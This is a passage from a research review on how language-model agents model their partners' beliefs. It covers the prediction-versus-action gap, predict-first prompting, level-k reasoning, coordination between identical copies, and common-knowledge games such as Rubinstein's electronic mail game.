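A large gap between acting and reporting remains on the hard set, but there is no average gap on the standard set. Two of the strongest models were better at acting than at reporting on the standard set. Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of its runs and Gemini-Flash completed 42.5%, while each answered 27.5% of the belief questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 was better at reporting, completing 12.5% of its runs and answering 34.2% of the questions correctly.

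Part of the difference comes from how Juneja and colleagues made the hard set. An AI agent wrote the tasks after seeing examples, and current models had failed to complete 90% of the examples used for the hard set, compared with 80% for the standard set. This selection pushed the acting score down without putting similar pressure on the reporting score. The same models' reporting score also more than doubled from the standard to the hard set, which suggests that the belief questions had become easier. Perhaps agents exchange fewer facts in a run that goes wrong, so there is less to keep track of.

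The zero is also less striking than it looks. The overall percentages come in steps of 2.5 points, which implies about 40 tasks per score. A model that succeeds in 5% of its runs, independently each time, would succeed three times in a row on about one task in 8,000. Three of the seven models also had missing runs, which Juneja and colleagues counted as failures.

The success rate is still low after these corrections. Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that agents had completed when every agent knew all the private facts. Once the facts were divided among them, the models failed about four runs in five even on the standard set. A manual check of 40 failures attributed 37 to how the agents handled differences in what each one knew. In one, an agent that knew which cabinet to use said so only after its teammates had put the object on the wrong one and used up their messages. In another,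 an agent opened a fridge but never told the teammates who needed to know. In a third, the only agent with a crucial fact sent its first message to a teammate it was blocked from reaching.

Juneja and colleagues also relaxed the rule that private facts must not include advice on coordination. The success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, because agents could follow the advice without working out what their partners knew. Much of the difficulty evidently lies in deciding what to do about a partner's ignorance, which an agent must still do after answering a belief question correctly.

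### Asking for the prediction first

If a model can predict its partner's choice but ignores the prediction, the obvious remedy is to ask for the prediction before the model chooses. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tried this with GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes, where it had kept choosing its preferred meeting place. If both players choose the football match, GPT-4 gets 10 points and its partner gets 7. If both choose the ballet, GPT-4 gets 7 and its partner gets 10. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

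The partner was a simple program that alternated between football and ballet. GPT-4 chose football every time, which earns 50 points over ten rounds, whereas matching the partner every time would earn 85. Akata and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move, and its predictions were correct from round 5. When it observed two other players in the same game, it identified the pattern by round 3. GPT-4 could therefore have predicted the partner's moves for at least half of the game in which it kept choosing football.

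Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 predict its partner's move and then use the prediction to choose its own, a technique they call "social chain-of-thought". GPT-4 then took turns from round 5 onwards, and its total rose from 50 to 71 if it matched its partner from then on. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played with the predict-first version coordinated with their partner more often and scored higher than those who played with ordinary GPT-4. In the prisoner's dilemma, predicting first made mutual cooperation slightly more common but did not significantly change people's scores.

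This is good evidence that prompted social reasoning can improve coordination, and that without the prompt GPT-4 either did not do the same reasoning or did not use it. It is weaker evidence about why the prompt helped, because the prompt added both a question about the partner and an intermediate step, and either could have helped. Without the prompt, GPT-4 had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), so it could not work anything out in writing first.

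Acting on a prediction does not always mean being more accommodating. In the prisoner's dilemma, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its partner would defect in one round and cooperate in all the others. GPT-4 defected throughout, which earns the most against such a partner.

The remedy was less reliable when Riemer and colleagues tested it on other models. Mixtral's predictions were 92.0% accurate when the researchers put them into its prompt, but it lost 0.643 points per round in rock-paper-scissors, no better than the 0.542 it lost without them. Llama 3 70B improved in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma when it answered a question about its partner's move before choosing its own. But in the Battle of the Sexes, where the method had helped GPT-4, Llama's average loss grew from 1.391 to 1.613.

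The information a prompt supplies seems to matter more than whether the prompt mentions other minds. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories in which somebody is unaware of an important fact. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. A model must say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

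GPT-4o was right about what people knew in 95.6% of stories, about what they would do in 49.5%, and about whether they had acted reasonably in only 15.3%. The last score is so far below chance that it suggests a consistent mistake, which is judging characters by what the reader knows. In an updated version of the study, GPT-5 scored 98.5%, 64.4% and 40.0% on the same questions. Newer models have since overtaken both, and the questions are about characters in a story, so the model never has to choose an action of its own. The results do show that a model can fail before that step, by correctly identifying what someone knows but not predicting what they will do as a result.

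Telling GPT-4o in general terms to consider everyone's mental state did not help it predict behaviour (47.3%). Asking it to think step by step helped somewhat (62.8%). In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o's step-by-step reasoning was that the neighbour would keep away because snakes are dangerous, which did not account for the fact that the neighbour could not know about the snake. Reminding the model of its own earlier answer about what the character knew worked much better (82.8%). With the same reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. Like Akata and colleagues' prompt, the reminder supplies a specific inference when the model needs it, whereas a model reasoning spontaneously would have to select that inference without help.

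### Results on newer models

More recent models still have a gap, but not necessarily at the same step. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play repeated hide-and-seek against computer programs. Each player chooses one of two places. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's scoring is the reverse. Because the programs follow known rules, the researchers can calculate exactly what each one believes and how likely it is to make each move.

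Xie and colleagues tested predict-first prompting on GPT-5.4, which was also among the models in the household tasks. The model had to describe its opponent's strategy, predict the next move and name the best reply before choosing its own move. Against an opponent that models how the other player learns, this raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9.0 points per 50-round match (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1). Its score as seeker rose by 1.7 points, which is compatible with no effect. Against an opponent that repeats winning moves and switches after losing ones, an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored about 27 points per match lower as seeker and 32 lower as hider with the added steps. For this model, however, the prompts with and without those steps also differed in other details.

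Xie and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's actual beliefs about its next move. Over 54 decisions, the share in which it chose the best available action rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. Llama 3 had lost points even when it knew its partner's exact move, whereas GPT-5.4 nearly always acted well on a correct belief. Its difficulty was inferring that belief from the record of play. Asking it to report the opponent's belief along with its forecast did not clearly make the forecast more accurate. The sample is small, at six matches. The contrast between the models also partly reflects their partners, because an opponent that keeps adjusting is much harder to predict than one that always plays rock.

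Xie and colleagues found another case of the reverse gap, showing that training on actions can improve a model's actions without giving it a usable picture of its partner. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves, and its results against the opponent it had trained on improved in both roles. But its estimates of how likely the opponent was to make each move were less accurate than answering "50%" every time.

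Other recent results suggest that the size of the gap depends heavily on the model. *DialToM* (2026) compares retrospective questions about mental states in dialogues with prospective ones, which ask a model to use those states to forecast how the conversation will continue. All 14 models did significantly worse on the prospective questions in all three kinds of dialogue. The effect size, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.24 to 0.33 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.87 to 0.90 for DeepSeek V3. A small gap can also mean that a model does badly on both kinds of question. Llama 3.1 8B had one of the smallest gaps because it was close to guessing on both.

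Some later models also coordinate well where GPT-4 did not. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the end of repeated Battle of the Sexes games, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. These scores do not show whether Claude predicted its partner or settled into a convention in some other way. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) recorded forecasts directly, in simulated nuclear crises where models predicted their opponent's action every turn. Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on an escalation scale where a strategic nuclear threat counts as 850, and it exploited the patterns it identified. Because the models made forecasts every turn, the simulation cannot show whether Claude would have been as effective without them.

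Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible reasons for a gap between prediction and action. The agent may be unable to model its partner, it may be able to but not do so spontaneously, or it may represent the partner's beliefs without using them to choose an action. Predict-first prompting succeeded with GPT-4, which suggests that GPT-4 had the ability but wasn't using it. GPT-5.4's difficulty in inferring beliefs from play looks more like a limit on the ability itself. The reason for failure may well vary between models, and it may also vary for the same model with different partners.

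Researchers have begun to separate these explanations by studying models' internal activity. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zhu and others of two small models reading false-belief stories. Probes could recover both what the character believed and what was true, and altering the activity along the directions the probes had found changed the models' answers. The represented beliefs therefore affected what these models said when asked about them. Researchers have not yet tested whether such representations also affect what a model does when nobody asks. Van Duijn and colleagues propose altering a model's activity in this way during a game such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. They know of no one who has done this.

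Evidence from working systems is even scarcer. *ToMAS* (2026) points out that the evidence for a gap between predicting a partner and acting on the prediction comes from abstract games, isolated questions and simulated households. When a team of software agents fails in practice, the cause may be that an agent misjudged what a teammate knew, but it may equally be a badly designed protocol or a misused tool.

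## How many steps of reasoning about each other's reasoning

An agent can act on a prediction of its partner and still fail to coordinate, because the partner is also acting on a prediction. For example, when two drivers meet on a narrow road, whether they swerve to the same side depends partly on how many steps of "I think that you think" each one reasons through. The number of nested steps is the order of an agent's reasoning.

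Each order builds on the one below it. An agent of order 0 does not treat its partner as a reasoner and simply reacts to the situation. An agent of order 1 assumes that its partner has order 0, works out what such a partner would do, and gives the best response. An agent of order 2 assumes that its partner has order 1, and so on. If *a*ₖ is the action of an agent of order *k*, and BR(*a*) is the best response to action *a*, then

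*a*ₖ = BR(*a*ₖ₋₁) for every *k* of 1 or more

The action *a*₀ has to come from somewhere else, such as a habit or a random choice. Because the chain stops after *k* steps, the agent avoids the endless regress that arises when two agents try to model each other completely. But the agent has to assume that its partner takes exactly one step fewer, and this may be false.

### How many steps people take

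Economists call this the level-k model. Nagel, as well as Stahl and Wilson, developed it in the 1990s to explain why people in experiments often depart from Nash equilibrium. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) illustrates the problem with a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Players of order 0 guess at random, so their average is 50. A player of order 1 therefore guesses 33, a player of order 2 guesses 22, and a player who reasons without limit guesses 0. Real groups usually average between 20 and 35.

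Camerer and colleagues proposed a variant, the cognitive hierarchy model, in which a player responds to a mixture of players of all lower orders. They assume the orders follow a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average number of steps. If that average is 1.5, a player of order 2 expects to meet three players of order 1 for every two of order 0. It therefore expects an average guess of 40 and guesses 27 instead of 22. An average of about 1.5 steps fits data from many games, though the estimate was 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds and 3.7 for game theorists.

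The level-k model fits the data about as well, but Camerer and colleagues object that it makes implausible predictions in some games. In one, firms decide simultaneously whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. If every player believes that all the others reason exactly one step less than they do, each added step reverses the decision, so players who reason an even number of steps enter when the market is small and those who reason an odd number enter when it is large.

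Both models assume that nobody expects to meet a player who reasons as deeply as they do. Camerer and colleagues defend this by pointing to evidence that people overestimate their skill relative to others. The assumption may cause only a small error in a mixed crowd, but it is always wrong when an agent meets a copy of itself.

### What a further step is worth in competition

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) used simulations in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* to measure the value of each order. Agents of orders 0 to 4 played four games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Three were versions of rock-paper-scissors. In the fourth, Limited Bidding, each player has tokens worth 1 to 5 and uses one per round, and the higher token wins.

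An order-0 agent in these simulations expects its opponent to repeat what it has done before. An order-1 agent looks at the game from its opponent's side. If it has been playing paper, it expects an order-0 opponent to predict more paper and choose scissors, so it plays rock. Higher-order agents do not always reason as deeply as they can. They keep a confidence level for each order of theory of mind, which falls when that order's prediction is wrong. It rises after a correct prediction only if no lower order would have given the same prediction.

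Agents of orders 1 and 2 clearly beat opponents one order below them. Order-3 agents had only a small advantage over order-2 agents, and order-4 agents had almost none over order-3 agents, so the faster learner usually won. Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, which might have limited the benefit of deeper reasoning, but the returns also diminished in a five-move version and in Limited Bidding.

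De Weerd and colleagues attribute the small advantage of order 3 to its opponent's behaviour. Both agents start by playing as if they had order 0. Each notices that its first-order predictions are correct and starts to play as order 1, and both then move up to order 2 in the same way. The opponent cannot reason any deeper, and all its predictions now fail, so it loses confidence in them and drops back to order 0. When the agent of order 3 adjusts to exploit this, the opponent recognises the adjustment and climbs again. These repeated changes of strategy make the opponent hard to model, even for an agent that reasons one step further.

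The same simulations suggest that theory of mind is sometimes a poor use of an agent's resources. In rock-paper-scissors, agents seemed to benefit more from remembering more of the opponent's past moves than from representing its beliefs, while in Limited Bidding theory of mind gave them a benefit that memory did not. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) also reports diminishing returns, in simulations of agents that traded with one another. First-order reasoning led to better trades and second-order reasoning improved them further, but higher orders added little.

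In a purely competitive game, an agent wants to reason one step ahead of its opponent, and the opponent wants to prevent this. The value of an extra step in a coordination problem depends on how many steps the partner takes, because both agents gain when their reasoning is compatible.

### A game in which both agents want to differ

An example is the game that pays two agents 5 points each when they choose different options and nothing when they choose the same one. Suppose both have just chosen A and each remembers only the last round.

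An agent of order 0 sees that its partner chose A and switches to B, the best response to what the partner just did. An agent of order 1 expects its partner to reason this way and switch to B, so it stays on A. An agent of order 2 expects its partner to reason like an agent of order 1 and stay on A, so it switches to B. Each further step reverses the choice again.

| Order of the agent | What it expects its partner to do after a match | What it does |
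|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing in particular | Switches |
| 1 | Switch | Stays |
| 2 | Stay | Switches |
| 3 | Switch | Stays |

Once two agents have coordinated by making different choices, they keep those choices, whatever their order of reasoning. An agent of order 0 stays because its choice is already the best response to its partner's last move. An agent of order 1 expects its partner to reason this way and stay, so staying is its best response too. The same argument applies at every higher order.

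Each pair's outcome therefore depends on whether the agents' orders are even or odd. If one is even and the other odd, one agent switches and the other stays, so they succeed immediately and earn 5 points in every round. If both are even, both agents switch to B, then both switch back to A, and they keep matching forever. If both are odd, each agent waits for the other to switch, so neither does and they also match forever.

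Two agents of order 1 fail because each has a wrong belief about the other, but a wrong belief does not always cause failure. An agent of order 1 that meets one of order 2 makes a correct prediction for the wrong reason. It expects its partner to switch because it believes the partner is not thinking about it. The partner actually switches because it has correctly predicted that the agent of order 1 will stay.

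An observer of this game could not distinguish an order-0 agent from an order-2 agent, because both always do the same thing. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) points out the same flaw in an earlier test of language models, a negotiation over a pool of items. If an order-0 agent claims some of the items, an order-1 agent's best response is to claim all the others, and an order-2 agent's best response to that is to claim the original items. The order-2 agent therefore makes the same claim as the order-0 agent, which does not reason about its partner at all.

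### Fixed orders in four tasks

Mu and colleagues tested these predictions with agents built on Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from 2024. Before an order-2 agent chose, its model received a prediction from a simulated order-1 partner, which itself contained a simulated order-0 agent. The surrounding code therefore fixed each agent's order.

Each pairing ran 30 times. The choosing game lasted 15 rounds, with a highest possible score of 75 points. It began from a match to prevent agents from coordinating by luck at the start. The agents knew either their partner's last choice or the running count of its past choices. Each pair also had 30 steps to reach its targets in each of two grid tasks, one open and one narrow, and 100 steps to deliver a soup in a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen. The table averages results over the two ways of assigning reasoning orders to players, and failed runs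 count as the full 30 or 100 steps.

| Orders of the two agents | Points, last choice known | Points, running count known | Steps, open grid | Steps, narrow grid | Steps, Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 97.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 44.0 |
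| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 |

The results in the simplest game match the derivation exactly. Pairs one order apart scored 75 in all 30 runs, and every other pair scored 0. Two agents that chose by coin toss each round, without any reasoning, would average 37.5 points, so the pairs that scored 0 did much worse than that, even when they had the running count.

The Overcooked results matter more, because the task is less artificial and its rules don't require the agents to make different choices. Pairs one order apart delivered the soup in 44 to 51 steps, depending on the orders and on which agent took which role. Other pairs averaged 84 to 100 steps, and two agents of order 0 never delivered it. Mu and colleagues describe a moment when two agents approach the pot. An agent of order 0 keeps going and competes for the same square, whereas an agent of order 1 sees that its partner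 is about to move there and waits.

Mu and colleagues conclude that agents coordinate when their orders are "aligned", meaning one apart. But they tested only orders 0, 1 and 2, where the pairs that are one apart are also the only pairs with one even and one odd order. In the choosing game, according to the derivation, agents of orders 0 and 3 would coordinate as well as agents one order apart. More generally, agents coordinate when their reasoning leads them to compatible actions. Being one order apart guarantees that at least one agent is right about its partner, which should help in many games but is not always necessary.

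### Learning the partner's order

If success depends on the partner's order, an agent can try to learn that order. Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that contains three hypothetical partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2. In each round, all three predict what the real partner will do. The agent acts on one of these predictions, then records which were wrong. De Weerd and colleagues' agents similarly weighted each order by its past accuracy.

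Mu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which prediction to use. "Follow-the-leader" always uses the hypothesis with the fewest errors. Hedge gives each hypothesis a weight and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. The weights start equal, and each wrong prediction multiplies a hypothesis's weight by about 0.37.

Follow-the-leader did very well with partners of fixed order, scoring 75 with partners of order 0 or 2 and 70 with a partner of order 1. It lost the 5 points by guessing wrong in the first round. The agent starts by giving all three hypotheses equal weight and evidently expects its partner to switch, so it stays. A partner of order 1 also stays, and the two fail to coordinate. The agent now has evidence that its partner stays, so it switches, and the pair coordinates for the remaining 14 rounds.

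Follow-the-leader scored 0 against its own copy. Both agents begin by expecting a switch, so both stay. Each concludes that its partner has order 1, expects it to stay again, and switches. Both have now switched, which counts against order 1. Each of the three hypotheses now has one error, so the agents are back where they started, and the cycle repeats until the game ends. Each agent learns from accurate evidence, but its copy updates in the same way at the same time, so the evidence is always one round out of date.

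Two Hedge agents scored 68.17. In the first round, each agent has a two-in-three chance of picking a hypothesis that predicts its partner will switch, in which case it stays; otherwise it switches. The probability that exactly one switches is 2 × ⅔ × ⅓, or 4/9. Once that happens, every hypothesis predicts that the partner will stay, so the pair remains coordinated. Tracking the weights through the later rounds gives an average of 1.28 lost rounds and a score of 68.6, very close to the measured score.

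Suppose two identical agents each switch independently with probability *s* after making the same choice. The probability that their next choices differ is 2*s*(1 − *s*). This is highest, at one half, when *s* is one half, and zero when *s* is 0 or 1. Agents that reason at a fixed order and always give the best response have an *s* of 0 or 1, so their choices continue to match. Two identical agents in identical positions can choose differently only if something outside their shared reasoning differs between them, such as a private random draw.

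An agent that does not model its partner is a useful baseline for judging how much the modelling contributes. This agent stays after a success and tosses a coin to decide whether to switch after a match. After a match, the pair therefore has an even chance of differing in the next round, whatever the partner does. The agent loses one round on average and scores 70 with every partner in the table.

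| Partner | Follow-the-leader | Hedge | Coin toss (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 75 | 73.1 | 70 |
| Order 1 | 70 | 70.0 | 70 |
| Order 2 | 75 | 72.9 | 70 |
| Its own copy | 0 | 68.2 | 70 |

In this game, estimating a partner's order gains at most 5 points over tossing a coin, and nothing when the partner is a copy of the agent. Coin tossing works so well here because there are only two options and one success solves the problem for good. It would work poorly in tasks like running a kitchen, which involve more options and repeated coordination.

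In the grid tasks, follow-the-leader again did poorly when paired with its own copy, taking 21 and 27 steps compared with about 8 and 9 for Hedge. In Overcooked, both versions took about 51 steps with their own copies, perhaps because a longer task gives two runs of the same model more chances to diverge.

The adaptive agents also worked well with partners that do not use a language model. In Overcooked, they finished in 48 to 49 steps when averaged over the different partners, compared with 56 to 65 for agents of fixed order. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning, with no explicit model of its partner, averaged 49. The experiment is good evidence that an adaptive order is better than a fixed one, but it does not show that an agent needs to reason about orders to be a flexible partner.

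### Whether language models can count the steps

In these adaptive agents, ordinary code does the bookkeeping and the language model only supplies the predictions. A model without this code would have to work out its partner's order itself.

Zhang and Sarkar tested four models released by 2026, using games in which nearly every order from 0 to 10 leads to a different action. In one game, each player asks for an amount between 50 and 70 and receives it, plus a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the other player, or 8 for asking for 1 less. If an agent of order 0 asks for 70, order 1 asks for 68, order 2 asks for 66, and order 10 asks for 50.

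When told how deeply their opponent reasoned, three of the models (Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro) chose the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. They reasoned far more deeply than people usually do. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right in only 41% to 54% of trials, but was within one step of the right answer in more than 90%. It calculated the individual best responses correctly but stopped one step too soon. Such a mistake has little effect in a game where neighbouring orders of reasoning lead to similar choices, but in the choosing game it would reverse the agent's action.

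The models did much worse in some games when they had to infer the opponent's order from 30 of its past moves. When those moves contained little noise, accuracy was 81% to 91% in the game just described but still below 3% in a bargaining game. Carrying out many steps of reasoning is evidently a different ability from telling how many steps a partner is taking.

This part of the experiment also gives some evidence of spontaneous social reasoning, since the models received no description of the opponent. Their written reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about their own choice in 6% of trials for Sonnet and 66% for DeepSeek. All four models were more accurate in the trials where they wrote this. DeepSeek, for example, was right in 21% of those trials and 10% of the others. The social reasoning may not have caused the difference, because such remarks could have been more common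 in the easier games.

### More options and noisier choices

Mu and colleagues looked for conditions in which orders matter less. They added a third option, C, to the choosing game and raised the model's temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes its output more random. When the agents knew only the last choice, pairs one order apart averaged 64 points instead of 75, and all other pairs averaged 57 instead of 0.

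With three options, the partner's choice of A leaves two best responses, B and C. An agent can predict that its partner will leave A but not which of the two it will choose. De Weerd and colleagues found the same problem in a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors in which each move loses to two others. Theory of mind helped less there, because an agent could understand its opponent's reasoning correctly and still not know which move it would make.

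The averages hide a case in which the expected result was reversed. An agent of order 1 paired with one of order 2 scored 46.5 when the agent of order 1 was the first player, and 61 with the roles exchanged. Orders 0 and 2, which should be a bad match, scored higher, at 64 and 66. Two agents that chose at random in every round would average 50. Mu and colleagues changed the number of options and the temperature together, so their results cannot show which change was responsible. The results do show that the sharp contrast between 75 and 0 is specific to a game with two options and nearly deterministic players.

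### Copies of the same reasoner

Mu and colleagues imposed both the reasoning and its depth, so their results support only an inference about spontaneous social reasoning. Suppose training leaves a model with a habit it cannot suppress of considering what its partner thinks, always to the same depth. Two copies of this model would then reason at the same order. If they are in identical positions, cannot communicate and choose almost deterministically, they risk the same failure as two agents of order 1. No experiment has tested this with agents whose social reasoning is spontaneous.

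The assumption that copies share an order has some support. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), models from the Qwen 2.5 family played the two-thirds guessing game. People's guesses are spread over several orders, but each model's guesses clustered at one or two points. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.44 (two-thirds of two-thirds of 100) at every temperature. For the smaller models, a higher temperature widened the cluster but did not produce the mixture of orders found among people. In a repeated game about contributing to a common fund, the models also did not revise their behaviour the way people do when they see what others contribute.

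These are small models from 2024, and larger ones may vary their depth of reasoning more. *CHBench* (2025) allows for this by describing each language model as a mixture of several levels. If a model's depth varies from one occasion to the next, two copies will sometimes differ by chance, and they will coordinate more often than the inference suggests.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests more directly how copies of a model behave in a symmetrical task. Five copies sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can eat. With no communication, copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of runs and copies of GPT-5.2 in 25%. Agents that chose their actions at random deadlocked in 13%. When Gemini's copies were instructed to vary the timing of each grab, they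 deadlocked in none of 20 runs, as expected from the argument about randomness.

Another of their results counts against the inference. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari told the copies of Gemini to reason about what the others would do, only one run in 20 ended in deadlock. All five copies had the same instruction, so if they had reasoned to the same depth and acted on it deterministically, they should have remained deadlocked. The longer reasoning may have made their choices more varied, or they may have used their different seats at the table to settle on different roles. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and it tested only one model, which newer ones have since overtaken.

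Removing social reasoning from the copies would not help either. Two agents of order 0 also scored 0 in the choosing game, and they were the worst pair in Overcooked. The danger comes from being identical in a task that requires different actions. An agent that always reasons about its partner faces this danger only if it ignores the possibility that the partner is a copy. If it considered this possibility, it would look for something that distinguishes it from its partner, such as a seat number, or toss a coin.

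## Agreeing on a choice when partners know different things

Two copies of an agent can use seat numbers to choose different roles only if both can see the numbers and each expects the other to use them. The same is true when agents have to make matching choices, where success depends on how many steps each agent reasons and what it knows about its partner's knowledge.

### Focal points and common knowledge

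Suppose two people who cannot communicate each pick a whole number from 1 to 100, and win a prize only if their numbers match. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, point out that only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, so random choices would match about once in a hundred tries. Real people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling, who described this behaviour in 1960, called such choices focal points, meaning options that stand out, so that agents who cannot communicate expect each other to choose them. Matching on 50 wins the same prize as matching on 37, so 50 works only because it stands out to both players and each expects it to stand out to the other.

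In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis used a similar idea to explain conventions. He defined a convention as a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem and sustains itself, because each person follows it expecting others to do the same. Lewis based that expectation on common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Shared knowledge is much weaker, because it requires only that everyone knows the thing.

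For example, a manager writes separately to two delivery agents that tonight's handover has moved from the south gate to the north gate. Both now know the new place, but the first agent may still go to the south gate because it thinks its partner has not heard. If it writes to its partner about the change, the partner learns that the first agent knows, but the first agent cannot tell whether its message arrived. A reply would confirm that it did, but the partner would not know whether the reply arrived. Each message adds one level of knowledge about what the other agent knows and leaves the next level uncertain. An announcement that both agents hear in each other's presence creates every level at once.

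Robert Aumann defined common knowledge mathematically in 1976. In his definition, two possible situations are linked if some agent cannot tell them apart. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every situation that can be reached from the real one by a chain of links of any length.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that many levels of shared knowledge can be worth much less than common knowledge. The names and odds below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, but the payoffs are slightly simplified.

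Lizzi and Joanna each choose A or B. The day is an A-day with probability 0.51 and a B-day with probability 0.49. A player who chooses A earns 2 points if it is an A-day and both choose A, and otherwise earns nothing. A player who chooses B earns 2 points if it is a B-day and both choose B, and otherwise loses 4 points. Only Lizzi learns which kind of day it is. On a B-day, the players' computers automatically exchange messages. Lizzi's sends the first message, Joanna's confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent.

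1. If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, it is an A-day. B would cost her 4 points whatever Joanna does, so she chooses A.
2. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either it is an A-day or Lizzi's first message got lost. The probability of an A-day is 0.51/(0.51 + 0.49 × 0.01), or about 99%, so Joanna chooses A.
3. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message, she knows it is a B-day, but has received no confirmation. Either her message got lost (probability 0.01) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.99 × 0.01). The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and in that case Joanna chooses A, by step 2. Even if Joanna would choose B in the other case, B would lose Lizzi about 1 point on average. She chooses A.
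4. If Joanna's computer has sent one message, she is in the same position. It is slightly more likely that her confirmation got lost than that Lizzi's answer to it did. If her confirmation got lost, Lizzi chooses A, by step 3, so Joanna chooses A as well.

The same argument applies after any number of messages, so both players always choose A and earn nothing on B-days, even when each knows that it is a B-day, knows that the other knows, and so on for several more levels. In Aumann's terms, a chain of situations, each of which one of the players cannot tell from the next, always leads back to an A-day.

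The players would do far better if they simply chose B whenever they knew it was a B-day. Lizzi would then average 1.94 points on B-days and Joanna 1.98. But Lizzi would have to choose B even when she had received no confirmation. Although this happens on only 2% of B-days, her reluctance to choose B then makes Joanna reluctant in the next case, and so on through the later cases, so the agreement fails.

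Agents that reason to a limited depth can avoid this. Suppose an order-0 agent follows the simple rule, and each higher-order agent best-responds to a partner one order below. Repeating the calculation above gives the number of messages each player's computer must have sent before she chooses B.

| Order of reasoning | Lizzi | Joanna |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
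| 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Unlimited | Never | Never |

Two agents of order 10 would still agree on B on about 90% of B-days. This fits a general result about models of limited reasoning. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) proves that these models' predictions do not depend on what agents believe at levels far beyond the depth they reason to.

The game shows that deeper social reasoning can destroy an agreement between two agents even when they have the same interests and neither has made a mistake. Software agents that confirm each other's messages over an unreliable network are in much the same position as Lizzi and Joanna. However, the game is theoretical and does not distinguish prompted from spontaneous reasoning.

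### A tailor and a surgeon choose a word

Language models have a more basic difficulty keeping track of even the first few levels. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) tests this with the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, shuffled separately for each copy. They win if they choose the same word without communicating. In one scenario, one copy is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

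When a tailor and a surgeon know each other's profession, the expected answer is "stitches", because the word belongs to both trades. The tailor might favour "fabric" and the surgeon "scalpel", but neither has a reason to expect the other to match that choice.

In the second condition, the tailor knows that its partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about its partner except that the partner knows this. The tailor should reason that the surgeon cannot aim for a tailor's word, or for a word common to both trades. The surgeon should expect its partner to use the one profession they both know, so both should choose "scalpel".

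When neither player knows the other's profession, "scalpel" and "fabric" each stand out only to the player with the matching job. Each player should ignore its own profession and look for a word that would stand out to anyone. Rocca and colleagues expect players to choose "bicycle", the only word unrelated to either profession.

Each of 14 models played 90 games, covering ten such scenarios in each of the three conditions with three different prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the expected word almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. Most of the other models did so in about 20% to 30% of games when only one player knew. When neither knew, most reached it in 10% to 30% of games if the prompt told them to think about their partner's knowledge, and in almost none with the other prompts. Two players choosing at random would match in 25% of games, but would both choose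 the expected word in only 6%.

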